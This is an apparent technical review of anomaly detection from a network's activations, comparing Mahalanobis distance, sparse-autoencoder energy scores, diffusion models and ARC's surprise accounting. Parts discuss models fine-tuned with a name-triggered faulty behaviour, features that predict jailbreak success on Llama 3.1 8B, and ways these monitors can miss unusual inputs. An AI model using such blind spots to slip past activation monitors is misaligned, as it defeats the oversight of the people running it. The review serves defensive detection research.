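The numbers in an activation can differ enormously in size. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as having massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. These values occur in a few fixed dimensions and on particular kinds of token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

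Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in its own standard deviations, so unequal scales are harmless in principle, but they can interfere with shrinkage. Suppose 4,095 directions have a variance of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 1,000. The average variance is then 245, and shrinking toward it with λ = 0.01 raises the variance of each ordinary direction from 1 to 3.4. This reduces the contribution of a five-standard-deviation shift in an ordinary direction from 18 bits to 5.

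Massive values are also far from Gaussian. If one token in a hundred has a value of 8,000 in some dimension and the others have values near zero, that dimension has a standard deviation of about 800. Each token with the value of 8,000 is then ten standard deviations from the mean, which adds 71 bits to its description length under a Gaussian model, even though the token is ordinary.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines a milder version of this problem in image features. The usual detector for classifiers fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means but a shared covariance, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. For many networks, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than these Gaussians predict. Images with long feature vectors got high anomaly scores whether or not they were foreign, and images with short ones got low scores. Single-colour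 images, including plain black ones, often produced short vectors and were classified as normal.

This helps explain why a better classifier can make a worse detector. SwinV2-B classified ImageNet photographs with 87.1% accuracy, but its detector accepted 58.2% of the foreign images in a collection called NINCO when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images. The detector for a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy, whose feature lengths were closer to Gaussian, accepted only 31.3%. Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians, which improved detection consistently across 44 networks. The rescaling discards any evidence in the length, so it treats length as mostly unhelpful for detection.

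### Neighbouring tokens

A prompt produces one activation per token at each layer. Adding up their code lengths would be correct if the activations were independent, but each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) projected activations from two language models onto the activations of the preceding tokens. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. By chance alone, 500 arbitrary directions would capture only about 12% of unstructured noise in 4,096 dimensions.

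If context explained 80% of the variance in every direction, a code that used it would be 1.16 bits shorter per direction, or about 4,760 bits shorter per token. Using context would also change which activations look unusual. Suppose values along one of these directions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the context predicts -0.5, and the actual value is 1. The deviation from the mean adds 0.7 bits to a code that ignores context, while the deviation from the prediction adds 8.1 bits to a code that uses it.

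Dependence between tokens also affects how much evidence a prompt provides. Suppose the five-standard-deviation shift persists for 100 tokens and adds 1,803 bits in total. If the other deviations were independent from token to token, the total would have a standard deviation of 653 bits, so the shift would add 2.8 standard deviations. If the other deviations were identical at every token, the standard deviation would be 6,530 bits, and 100 tokens would provide no more evidence than one. Real activations fall between these two cases. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that feature signals in a model's activations outlast the tokens that trigger them, and fade more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

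An engineer can allow for this by comparing the total for a new prompt with the totals for whole held-out prompts of similar length. The lengths should be similar because the statistics of the activations change with position. Lubana and colleagues estimated that the number of dimensions in which activations vary rises steadily through a text, so a Gaussian fitted to all positions together may fit both the beginning and the end poorly.

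### Which directions to count

The Gaussian code gives equal weight to a one-standard-deviation departure in any direction, but most directions may be irrelevant to a particular anomaly. Li and colleagues measured the effect on the same four ImageNet classifiers. They computed principal components from normal and foreign features together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

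The experiment uses foreign images both to compute the components and to choose how many to keep, so it shows what a detector could gain from having those images in advance. The best components also differed between foreign collections. Those that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

Li and colleagues took the Gaussians fitted to the features of ResNet-50 and gradually replaced their covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores the features' actual spread. As they did this, the Gaussians fit normal images steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better, so the code that used the fewest bits on normal features was the worst detector. This is stronger evidence for the fourth view than the similar experiments on pixels, because people use Mahalanobis distance in practice and the experiment changed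 only the covariance.

Moving the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix reduces the weight of low-variance directions. That helped here, but *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) finds that low-variance directions, which contribute little to classification, can help reveal anomalous inputs. The two results are compatible because the useful directions depend on where the foreign inputs lie.

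Subtracting a second code can reduce the weight of irrelevant directions without using foreign examples. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance under the class Gaussians minus the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. Deviations that are equally unlikely under both Gaussians cancel. The method improved detection of foreign images that resemble the training classes, but Li and colleagues found that it helped little or not at all with vision transformers, and sometimes made detection worse.

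### The Quirky language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the most direct test on language models. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input because the network's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

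The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested how well the detectors separated Bob prompts from Alice prompts on hard questions with new names. A good detector had to respond to the change in how the model answered, but not to the change in difficulty.

Mahalanobis distance in the residual stream had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the mean over the detectors tried and the result of the best one.

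| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | not learned | not learned |

No detector worked on every task and model. Llama never learned the Bob behaviour for the science questions, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn the behaviour for populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. The science questions were also an unusually harsh test for Mistral, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard one.

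An earlier account by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, shows how an irrelevant change can affect the score. In layer 16 of Mistral, the first principal component of the population activations separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions. A Gaussian code fitted to easy questions uses more bits for inputs that deviate along either component, although only the first indicates the faulty rule. In the same account, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components lowered its average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796, so the low-variance directions helped in this case.

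Johnston and colleagues also divided the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. The five-standard-deviation shift in the 4,096-dimensional example has a ratio of 0.006, but a detector that knew the direction of the shift would be almost perfect.

A more flexible density model did not help. The researchers trained a normalizing flow on the original Llama's activations and used its density directly as a score, which gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Applying Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output raised this to 0.737. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the flow's density modeled what was normal for the original model, whereas the Mahalanobis distance used the trusted prompts. But it shows that a code length is informative only relative to a suitable set of normal examples.

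The best average results came from detectors that could also examine the unlabelled test prompts as a group. One of these, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The group gives a detector some information about the foreign source that a monitor would not have if it must stop the first anomalous prompt.

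### Coding the label instead

Another approach from the minimum description length tradition is to encode the label that a classifier predicts from the activation. A label comes from a finite list, so its code length does not depend on a rounding step. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) use this approach in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

Their method imagines that the new input has each possible label in turn. For each label, it adds the input and that label to the training set, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to the label. These probabilities come from different models, so they usually add up to more than 1. Dividing each by the sum gives a valid distribution, called the predictive normalised maximum likelihood. The logarithm of the sum is the regret,

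Γ = log2 Σ (probability of label i after refitting with label i),

which is the number of extra bits this distribution needs compared with a model that knew the label in advance. The same kind of correction appeared when each coin string chose its own best-fitting coin and the probabilities added up to 40.

If adding a single example can make the model give any label a high probability, the sum of the probabilities is large and the training data provide little information about this input. The sum is about 1, and the regret close to zero, when the refitted models hardly differ from the original.

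Refitting a large network for every label would be far too slow, so Bibas and colleagues derive a formula for a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns the layer's outputs into probabilities. They approximate refitting with a least-squares update. Let p_i be the original probability of label i, x the input vector and X the matrix of training vectors. When the training vectors span every direction, define

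u = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x and h = u / (1 + u).

The regret is then

Γ = log2 Σ p_i / (p_i + p_i^h (1 - p_i)).

u resembles a squared Mahalanobis distance, except that it is measured from zero instead of from the mean and shrinks as the training set grows. When x lies along directions in which the training vectors are large, u is small and h approaches 0. If x has a component orthogonal to every training vector, h is 1.

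Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one label a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The regret rises with h as follows:

| h | Regret in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.44 |

At h = 1 the sum becomes Σ 1/(2 - p_i). (The paper prints p_i² there, which does not follow from its formula.) With ten classes the regret is at most 2.46 bits, compared with thousands in the Gaussian code. The regret measures how much the label could depend on one extra example, rather than how unlikely the input is, so an improbable input can have a regret near zero if its label is clear.

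Bibas and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer of a deep network, keeping the network fixed. They rescale every feature vector to length 1 because foreign images tended to produce shorter vectors, which would have lowered the regret for those images. Like Müller and Hein's method, this rescaling is a choice about the features that the theory does not require.

The tests covered 74 combinations of networks, training sets and out-of-distribution images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding the regret to a detector that uses only the classifier's highest probability raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.962 for house numbers and from 0.306 to 1.000 for Gaussian noise. Stronger detectors usually gained less. For example, a method based on correlations between features improved from 0.973 to 0.984 for house numbers. With another detector, the regret slightly lowered the AUROC in two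 of 16 comparisons.

The main comparisons do not include a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, or the reverse, although such similar photographs are among the hardest cases for other methods. The regret is also computed from the features alone, so an image of a dog with the same features as an image of a cat has the same regret. All the experiments use image classifiers, but a language model also ends in a linear layer followed by a softmax, so the same formula could be applied with the vocabulary as the labels.

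## Measuring the code length of activations in language models

A Gaussian code describes an activation by its deviation from the mean in every direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to detect unusual inputs. They reason that if an activation needs many features and the SAE still reconstructs it poorly, the input takes many bits to describe and is therefore improbable given the training data.

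The SAE works in two steps. For an activation x, an encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where each entry z_i is the strength of one feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which switches most features off. A decoder then computes x̂ = Dz, which adds up one fixed direction for each active feature, scaled by its strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x - x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features.

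Suresh and colleagues combine the error and the features into an energy score:

energy = ‖x - x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 - p_i) / p_i).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training set, and p_i is the fraction of training examples on which feature i fires. The first term is large when the SAE reconstructs the activation poorly, and the second is large when rare features fire strongly.

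### The price of a feature

To see how close this is to a code length, suppose that features fire independently. Recording that feature i is on then takes -log2 p_i bits, and recording that it is off takes -log2(1 - p_i) bits. Recording that every feature is off takes the same number of bits for all inputs. Each active feature adds log2((1 - p_i) / p_i) bits to that number, which is the difference between recording it as on and recording it as off.

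| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Bits if on | Bits if off | Extra bits when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.001 | 9.96 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 6.63 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 3.17 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | -3.17 |

Encoding the activation of a feature that fires 10% of the time takes as many bits as encoding a tail from the 90% coin. The logarithm in the energy score is therefore the right code length for an active feature, but the score then multiplies it by the feature's strength. A feature with a firing rate of 0.1% adds 1 to the score at strength 0.1 and 50 at strength 5 (with base-2 logarithms). A code would use 10 bits at either strength, plus some bits to specify the strength.

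Those further bits can also grow with the strength, but at a different rate. If a feature's strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, stating a strength of z_i takes z_i / (m ln 2) bits plus a constant. Each increase of m in the strength then adds 1.44 bits, whether the feature is rare or common.

The score also adds up the features' code lengths as though the features fired independently, but many don't. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, discuss an "animal" feature and a "bird" feature, where every bird is also an animal. Suppose animals appear on 2% of tokens and birds on 1%. When a bird appears, encoding the features separately takes 5.6 bits for the animal and 6.6 for the bird, or 12.3 in total when the unrounded values are added. Half of the animal tokens are birds, so a code that includes the bird feature only when the animal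 feature fires takes 5.6 + 1 = 6.6 bits for the pair.

The error term has a different problem, which is that it grows much more slowly than the code length of the error. If the errors behave like Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of d directions, encoding the error takes ‖x - x̂‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant, and the median s is about dσ². Doubling s from its median then adds only 1 to the energy score but d / (2 ln 2) bits to the code length. That is 369 bits for a model with 512 numbers per activation and 2,955 bits for one with 4,096.

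The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiplied every activation by ten and rescaled the SAE to match, the strengths would become ten times larger, and so would the feature term. The error term would stay the same because it is a ratio.

A complete code for the activation would have a length of

Σ log2((1 - p_i) / p_i) over active features + bits for their strengths + ‖x - x̂‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant.

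This is still the length under one particular code, which depends on the SAE. A badly trained SAE increases the length for every input, and one trained on the wrong kind of text increases it for inputs that the language model handles well.

### Counting every bit

Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits more carefully, for another purpose. They want to choose between SAEs, and they propose picking the one that gives the shortest description of the activations. They imagine sending each activation to a friend as a list of active features, along with a decoder that the friend can reuse for every activation. With L0 active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, the list takes at most about

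L0 × (B + log2 D) bits.

For an SAE trained on GPT-2 with 65 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, the dictionary could contain an entry for every possible activation, so only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for this case, with 128-token sequences and a vocabulary of 50,257. They multiply the 7 bits by the 1,999 bits needed to pick the entry, but the formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE's 1,405.

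As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with sending the activation directly favours the SAE, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and its code leaves out the rest. If the variance of both the activation and the error is spread evenly over the 768 directions, we estimate that encoding the error instead of the activation saves ½ log2(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per direction at the same precision, or 1,473 bits in total. The list of features takes 1,405 bits, so sending both the features and the error saves 68 of the 5,376 bits needed to send the activation directly. A code that used the features' firing rates would save somewhat more, but most of the apparent compression comes from leaving out the error.

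Their own method sets a tolerance for the error. They train several SAEs that all reach the same error, round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and pick the SAE whose features have the lowest total entropy. On handwritten digits from MNIST, very sparse SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. An SAE of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes.

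Their work also shows why counting active features is a poor substitute for counting bits. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can learn one feature for each property, or it can learn three features that never fire together, one each for "A only", "B only" and "both". Learning three features always lowers the average number of active features, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough.

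| How often A and B occur together | Average active features, two learned | Average active features, three learned | Bits, two learned | Bits, three learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The number of features that an input activates therefore depends partly on how the SAE divided up its dictionary. Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs from three more random starting points and found nearly identical energy distributions, but an SAE with a different dictionary size could still split features differently.

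### Typos and Shakespeare

Any such detector is hard to test on a large language model because the training data includes almost everything. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small model only on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos. The model has the GPT-2 design, with 25 million parameters and 512 numbers per activation. It takes one character at a time as input, so a typo cannot change how the text is divided into tokens. The researchers then made typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones from nearby keys or changing capitalisation, with at most one typo per word.

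The number of different features active over a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than for clean text. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, meaning they stand for concepts the text doesn't contain, but the count shows only that the activations became more varied.

The mean energy score rose less, by 7.7%, from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. The error term equals 1 for a training activation with the median error, so nearly all of the 527.9 must come from the features, unless a few activations have enormous errors. The score therefore mostly measures the features, even though the two terms are supposed to be on a similar scale.

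An appendix compares how well three scores separate clean stories from misspelled ones. The energy score and Mahalanobis distance both use the activations. The third, an entropy score, is a conventional measure of model uncertainty. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

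At 80%, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean caught 99.8% of misspelled stories and flagged 2.3% of clean ones. At 20%, the distributions for clean and misspelled stories overlap heavily. If both are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.815 means a threshold flagging 1% of clean stories would catch only about 15% of misspelled ones.

The energy score slightly outperforms Mahalanobis distance at both levels, but the test omits an obvious comparison with the code length of the text itself. Entropy, the third score tested, measures how uncertain a model's predictions are rather than how many bits the actual text took. A model trained on text without typos should need many bits for each misspelled character, so the text's code length might detect these typos better than any of the three scores.

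Suresh and colleagues argue that the energy score captures something distinct, because its correlations with entropy and Mahalanobis distance were below 0.09 in absolute value at 20% typos. At 80% typos, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.66. A large change in the text shifts all three scores together, but after a small change, most of the variation in each score comes from ordinary differences between stories, which affect the three scores differently. A low correlation can therefore come from noise as well as from extra information.

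Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the energy score carries extra information. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with typos into ten groups by energy and trained a copy of the small model on each group. The copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile ended with a loss over 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. Sorting by entropy or Mahalanobis distance gave smaller improvements. The model evidently learned more about typos from the high-energy stories.

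The experiments with Llama 3.1 8B found a similar but weaker effect. With an SAE of 65,536 features at layer 19, the mean energy of TinyStories text rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words contained typos, but the energies of the clean and altered text overlapped more than in the small model. Typos in just 5% of question words also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. More features became active as accuracy fell, but the typos caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the extra features caused the wrong answers.

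The score also responds to style, not only to spelling. Under the small model, passages of Shakespeare had a mean energy of 600.4, higher than that of stories with typos in half the words. Modern poems averaged 558.0.

### Text that is too simple

All of these foreign texts are more varied than the training stories. TinyStories is deliberately simple, so almost any other English text is likely to need more features. The experiment resembles training an image model on house numbers and testing it on photographs, and long codes detect foreign images well in that direction. A harder test would train the model and the SAE on Shakespeare and then give them children's stories, or a single sentence repeated for a page.

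The energy score would probably miss such inputs if they activate a few common features that rebuild them accurately. For this score, Suresh and colleagues test only thresholds above the mean, so a very low score always passes, like the string of 1,000 heads under the first view. A second threshold below the mean would be easy to add, and it would catch inputs whose energy is too low, as long as normal text seldom scores that low.

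The formula also gives a negative weight to any feature that fires on more than half of training examples, a fault that a lower threshold would not fix. If a feature that normally fires 90% of the time fires at ten times its usual strength, a proper code would use more bits for this highly unusual activation, but the feature term falls by ten times the usual amount. If the SAE reconstructs the activation well, the error term stays small, and a rare feature firing at the same time could cancel the drop and make the score look normal.

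### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also applied the idea to jailbreaks. They gave 9,938 prompts from a public collection to Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 4,571 and refused 5,367, as judged by another model. For each prompt, they recorded which SAE features were active at the last token.

They then picked the 100 features most correlated with success. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these features, and failed ones activated 5.3. Part of this gap comes from choosing features that fired more often on successes. With 65,536 features to choose from, chance could produce a gap of up to about 1.7 even if no feature were related to success, assuming that features fire independently and that the same prompts were used to pick the features and to count how many fired.

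The remaining gap is probably real, but it shows only that some features predict success. If they had picked the 100 features most correlated with failure, failed jailbreaks would have had the higher count. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features in total, which is fairer evidence because it involves no selection. A detector based on the number of additional features classified 68.0% of failures and 67.4% of successes correctly. If the additional features are the 100 picked for their correlation with success, the labels were already used to build that detector.

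Every prompt in this comparison is a jailbreak attempt, so the results don't show how unusual jailbreaks look among ordinary prompts. A longer code also doesn't explain why a jailbreak works. A successful prompt might be more elaborate, which would activate more features and might also make it more persuasive.

To defend the model, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned it so that the features of successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The defence is useful, but it doesn't depend on the code-length argument, because pushing activations towards those of refused prompts should produce refusals whether or not the original activations were improbable.

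### A diffusion model of activations

An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, and a Gaussian code assumes that activations form an ellipsoid. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoid both assumptions by training a diffusion model on one billion residual stream activations from a middle layer of Llama. They mix each activation x with Gaussian noise ε,

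x_t = (1 - t) x + t ε,

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). Given x_t and t, a network predicts the difference u = ε - x, and its squared error is the diffusion loss. To generate an activation, the trained model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions back to t = 0 in small steps.

Nobody can judge by eye whether a generated activation is realistic, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to compare 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones. A smaller distance is better, and the distance between two samples of real activations is the lowest we can expect.

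| Vectors compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The diffusion model did better even though the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing real activations. But the Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the two sets of activations. A Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also score close to the lowest possible distance, so these figures cannot show that the diffusion model is a better code than Mahalanobis distance. Plots of the first two principal components are a little more informative, and in them the generated activations were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

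A second test put rebuilt activations back into Llama 8B and measured how much its prediction loss rose. The loss rose by 0.198 with the SAE and by 0.051 with the diffusion model, which started from an equal mixture of the real activation and noise. The two methods were not limited to the same number of bits. With equal amounts of signal and noise in each of 4,096 directions, the mixture can carry up to half a bit per direction, or 2,048 bits. An SAE with, say, 50 active features out of 32,768 and 7 bits for the strength of each active feature would use about 1,100 bits.

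The diffusion loss fell smoothly as Luo and colleagues used more computation, and its distance from an estimated floor of 0.52 halved with every 60-fold increase. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that read protein sequences. A lower loss is a good sign for a density model because the loss limits the code length.

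Imagine sending an activation by first sending a version so noisy that it contains almost no information, then refining it in many small steps. Each step costs few bits if the network already predicts the refinement well, and more if it predicts badly. The total cost of all the steps is the length of a real code, so it cannot be shorter on average than the best code that the model allows. Järve and colleagues give the general bound for this kind of model. For the mixture that Luo and colleagues use, it works out as

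-ln p(x) ≤ ∫ ((1 - t) / t) × E‖u - û‖² dt + small terms,

where û is the network's prediction, E averages over the noise, and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.

The factor (1 - t)/t is 9 at t = 0.1 and 1/9 at t = 0.9, so an error at the lower noise level counts 81 times as much. The plain training loss lacks this factor, so ranking activations by loss can give a different order than ranking them by the bound. The integral also has to start at a noise level above zero. Near t = 0 the noise is unpredictable, and each halving of the starting level adds about one bit per dimension, just as halving the rounding step does.

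A low weighted loss guarantees a high density under the model, but a high loss may mean either that the density is low or that the bound is loose.

Luo and colleagues suggest that high loss under their diffusion model "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations", but they leave testing this to future work. Their steering experiments give the idea some indirect support. Adding a large vector to Llama's activations can change its behaviour but also makes its text less fluent. Adding noise to the altered activations and then removing it with the diffusion model made the text more fluent for the same change in behaviour. The diffusion model evidently moves unusual activations closer to ordinary ones, but this doesn't show whether its loss would separate unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones.

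The nearest test on a language model gives little reason to expect a large gain over simpler methods. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, averaged the activations of Qwen3 models over each text and trained a small diffusion model on the averages. Instead of the loss, they computed

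T = ‖gradient of log density‖² / (-sum of its second derivatives)

at a fixed noise level, and flagged texts whose T was uncommon among normal ones. For a standard Gaussian, T is the squared distance from the centre divided by the number of dimensions, which is close to 1 for almost every sample. The method can therefore flag activations that are too close to the centre as well as too far away.

They tested it on CLINC150, which contains requests to a virtual assistant, including some outside the assistant's supported topics. They also tested it on film reviews from SST against text from other sources. The table gives AUROCs.

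| Model | Test | Diffusion model, T | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | CLINC150 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3 4B | CLINC150 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | SST | 0.764 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3 4B | SST | 0.949 | 0.951 |

The diffusion model never beat the Gaussian with these language models. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the underlying model improves. Averaging the vectors over a text also tends to make them more Gaussian, so a diffusion model of single tokens might gain more from its flexibility.

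For image classifiers, Järve and colleagues found that a diffusion model's likelihood was nearly useless with ImageNet-200 as the normal data. Its average AUROC for detecting images that were similar to the normal data but came from outside it was 0.522, against 0.709 for a simple Gaussian. A score based on the diffusion loss reached 0.809, but it compared the losses for the classifier's five most likely labels, so it used class information that the likelihood lacked.

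Looking for high loss can also miss unusual inputs, just as looking for long codes can with images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, warn that a diffusion model may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as normal ones, or better. They add a second score, based on the sensitivity of the network's intermediate features, and report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest earlier methods. An activation from very simple text might likewise be easy to denoise, even if it is unusual for the prompts that a monitor normally receives.

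### The bits in an explanation

All of these methods encode the activation itself, so they charge for every unusual detail, including details that have no effect on what the model does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies ways to verify the behaviour of neural networks, proposes encoding the behaviour instead. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a method for measuring how well an explanation accounts for something a network does:

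total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits. The first counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, or equivalently its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains once we accept the explanation. The sum has the same form as a two-part code in MDL, with the explanation in place of the hypothesis.

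ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Better explanations reduce the total surprise as follows.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
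| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so using 1 bit to specify the gate lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log2(1/0.75) bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe, one for each pair of matching positions, and makes the two halves tend to disagree. This raises the probability of TRUE only to 0.781, so the pattern saves about as many bits as it takes to describe.

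Describing how the ANDs and ORs match takes seven more bits. Together, the patterns make one half the exact opposite of the other, so one half or the other is always true and nothing remains to explain. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so barring a fluke, it has no hidden structure that would allow a shorter explanation.

For anomaly detection, an engineer could fit an explanation to a network's behaviour on trusted inputs, then flag new inputs on which the behaviour is surprising. Suppose the explanation for a network that does addition predicts the correct sum with probability 0.999. A correct answer has about 0.001 bits of surprise and a wrong one has at least about 10, regardless of how strange the activations look. An irrelevant change, such as harder questions, adds no surprise as long as the explanation still predicts the answers.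 But the method would miss a correct answer produced by an abnormal process, unless the explanation also covers the intermediate steps.

ARC presents this use as a research plan. The explanation might be a model of the activations whose parameters an optimiser tunes to minimise total surprise. ARC expects to have to tune them while the network is training, because an explanation has to account for how training shaped the network, including any hidden backdoor.

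The accounting also requires a reference class, a set of alternatives that defines what would have happened by chance. ARC's example leaves this choice implicit, and the reference class changes within the table. The 256 bits in the first row come from comparing the circuit with a random list of 256 outputs, while the 23 bits in the last row come from comparing it with random circuits of the same shape, in which every gate and every NOT is a coin flip. Such a random circuit has exactly the patterns in the table with probability 2^(-23), so if we use random circuits as the reference class from the start, an output that is always TRUE has at most 23 bits of surprise before any explanation.

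The one bit for noticing the OR gate also depends on the choice of reference class. If designers ended 90% of their circuits with an OR, noticing one would take 0.15 bits instead of 1. For a neural network, the reference class could be networks with random weights, or networks that the same training process might have produced from other starting points. A behaviour that almost every trained network learns would be extremely surprising compared with random networks, but hardly surprising compared with other trained ones.
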